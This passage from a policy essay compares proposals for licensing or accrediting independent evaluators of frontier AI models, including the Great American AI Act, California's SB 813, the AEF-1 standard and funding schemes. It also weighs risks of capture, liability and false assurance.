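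The strictest proposal is the federal Great American AI Act, by a Republican and a Democratic member of the House. It would create in law a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an earlier name of the centre now called CAISSI. The centre would set qualifications for IVOs, license them, receive their findings and suspend or revoke their licences. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted materials.

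Developers support outside assessment but disagree about who should control it. OpenAI backed the Illinois law and both California laws. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would still prefer federal rules, so that standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access are consistent. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that states shouldn't conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have better resources and access to classified systems.

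Anthropic's position has been less clear. In June it published a policy framework that would require developers to use independent evaluators, and it suggested that governments explore licensing those evaluators. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that in October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. One argument against licensing is that an agency that can't judge how well evaluators elicit a model's capabilities might license whoever has the best paperwork and keep out better evaluators. But without licensing, developers would decide who counts as qualified.

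The state laws' timelines also don't match. Illinois will require audits from 1 January 2028. That is also California's deadline for publishing its criteria for IVOs, and California's deadline for the register is a year later. Firms that no state has vetted will therefore probably carry out the first audits that an American state requires.

### Standards that evaluators write themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1, which *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as covering the conditions of an evaluation. Evaluators have to disclose who they are, what they tested, how their access was limited, whether anyone could restrict what they published, and any conflict of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They should also be free to choose their own methods, rather than only confirming the developer's.

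These disclosures would help a reader more than most certificates do. A reader who knew that Pellworth's outside testers had two days, no search tool and a contract that let Pellworth edit the report would be suspicious of a score of 12%. Readers can also check whether a report contains the disclosures, while accreditation assessment files are usually confidential.

But AEF-1 doesn't establish that the testers were competent. A poor team could disclose everything and still get 12%. AEF-1 also seems to involve no approval that anyone could withdraw. A professional association could add one. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, recommends that such associations vet applicants, publish lists of members, investigate complaints and expel members when appropriate. It also suggests that members agree to let the association see information about their clients so it can check their work. Developers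 would have to accept that clause, and those that already limit what METR can publish might refuse.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has published its members' approach to third-party assessments. It describes them as a way to confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or supply expertise the company lacks, "where appropriate", and the company decides when they are appropriate.

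### The options side by side

| | Who judges technical skill | Who can withdraw approval | Who pays | How fast requirements can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing accreditation | The accreditation body's assessors, with outside experts if it hires them | The accreditation body | Evaluators pay the accreditation body, and developers usually pay evaluators | Years for an ISO standard, probably less for a national programme |
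| Auditor of auditors | The new body, partly by having audits repeated | The new body | Several sources fund the body, and at AAL-3 developers may not pay their auditors | Meant to match private companies, but a government must approve the standards |
| British professional register | A professional body, not yet chosen | The same body | Probably professionals and their employers | Unknown, as the skills framework isn't finished |
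| California's SB 813 | A state agency, advised by working groups | The agency | Developers may pay IVOs, but not according to the result | The agency can revise its criteria without a new law |
| Great American AI Act | A federal centre | The centre | Developers hire IVOs | The centre sets the standards of practice |
| AEF-1 | Nobody | Nobody | Not part of the approval question | As fast as evaluators can agree |

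Only the federal draft would give the decision to a body that tests frontier models itself. CAISI's staff could recognise a serious attempt to elicit a model's capabilities, which is a large advantage over a state agency or an accreditation body. But the centre is small and also has to promote American AI. If it had to license evaluators as well, it might have fewer people to test models.

California's agency will probably have the hardest time judging applicants' skill, because it has to write criteria for a field in which it has no testing record. But applicants must submit their methods, so the agency could show those methods to specialists before deciding, and ask why an applicant used only one scaffold. The law doesn't require it to do either.

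### Who would control the approvers?

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the people it is supposed to oversee. The risk is high in frontier AI because few people can judge a frontier evaluation, and many of them have worked for or own shares in the developers. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's supervision.

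It would also give people from outside AI and auditing significant representation on the oversight body's board, and let several governments appoint and remove board members so that no single government could control the board. Shared control matters because the White House has already interrupted British testing and could similarly pressure an American licensing centre over which evaluators it approves. But governments that disagree about AI might not agree on a board.

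Financial independence is harder to ensure. In other professions, a client threatens an auditor's independence when it supplies more than about 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that almost any specialist evaluator would exceed that limit. The paper suggests that a higher limit may be necessary, or that evaluators could also work for other AI companies.

A common fund would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they test. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into one, and that the Frontier Model Forum start it. No single company could then punish an evaluator by refusing to pay. But the Forum is the developers' own association, so together they could still cut off funding to an evaluator they all disliked. An independent trustee or a compulsory levy would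 be safer, though developers would still control access to their models.

### Would approval shut out small evaluators?

Much of what the public knows about frontier models comes from small organisations. A large consultancy can employ a compliance department to prepare an application for approval, but a team of eight researchers would have to stop testing to write one. An approval system could therefore favour firms that are good at applications.

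The cost of approval may matter less than it seems, because even an AAL-1 audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Delay is a bigger problem, since an evaluator that waited a year for approval would miss several generations of models. Specialist endorsements would help, because a biosecurity laboratory could qualify for biology alone and work under a larger firm responsible for the whole audit. A university team could take part in the same way.

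Liability could also drive small evaluators away. An evaluator that earned $400,000 for a report could face a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after the report came out. It might rationally refuse to test the riskiest models, which most need testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. The protection has to be narrow, or the victims of an accident could have nobody to sue. An organisation would also have to decide what counts as recognised practice, which again raises the question of who approves evaluators.

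Small evaluators could stay outside a voluntary system such as California's and keep publishing. That works until insurers, customers or governments accept only approved evaluators. The system is then effectively mandatory, and its entry requirements matter a great deal.

### Would approval make people trust bad evaluations?

TÜV Rheinland was an approved body when it audited the maker of the PIP breast implants, and its approval made the implants easier to sell. An approved evaluator that reports a low score for a dangerous model could do similar harm, because a regulator would be less likely to question the score. California's law requires a prominent statement that the state's criteria don't amount to an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers will read it.

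The assurance levels are a better safeguard because they come with a list of what each kind of audit can't detect. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a sample conclusion for AAL-1, in which auditors report that they found no evidence of a danger during three weeks of testing through an interface. That sentence is much harder to mistake for a promise that the model is safe. Companies will still be tempted to advertise the level without the sentence.

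Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that one test isn't enough, because the same input can produce different outputs and a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Approving the evaluator rather than the model has the advantage that the approval doesn't expire with each new version of the model, though the evaluator's reports do.

Supporters of approval reply that having no approval is worse, because anyone can already sell an evaluation and customers can't tell good ones from bad ones. They also think approval has to come before compulsory audits. The California committee that examined SB 813 noted that earlier bills had failed to impose audits, and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that California's framework was a first step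 towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

That is a good argument for starting early, but it also makes a bad start more harmful. Once a law requires developers to use approved evaluators, an approver that can't recognise poor elicitation will give weak evaluators guaranteed customers. The first approval criteria should therefore include a practical test, such as giving applicants a model with a hidden ability that the approver knows about and seeing whether they find it. So far, neither the American laws nor the British plan includes such a test.
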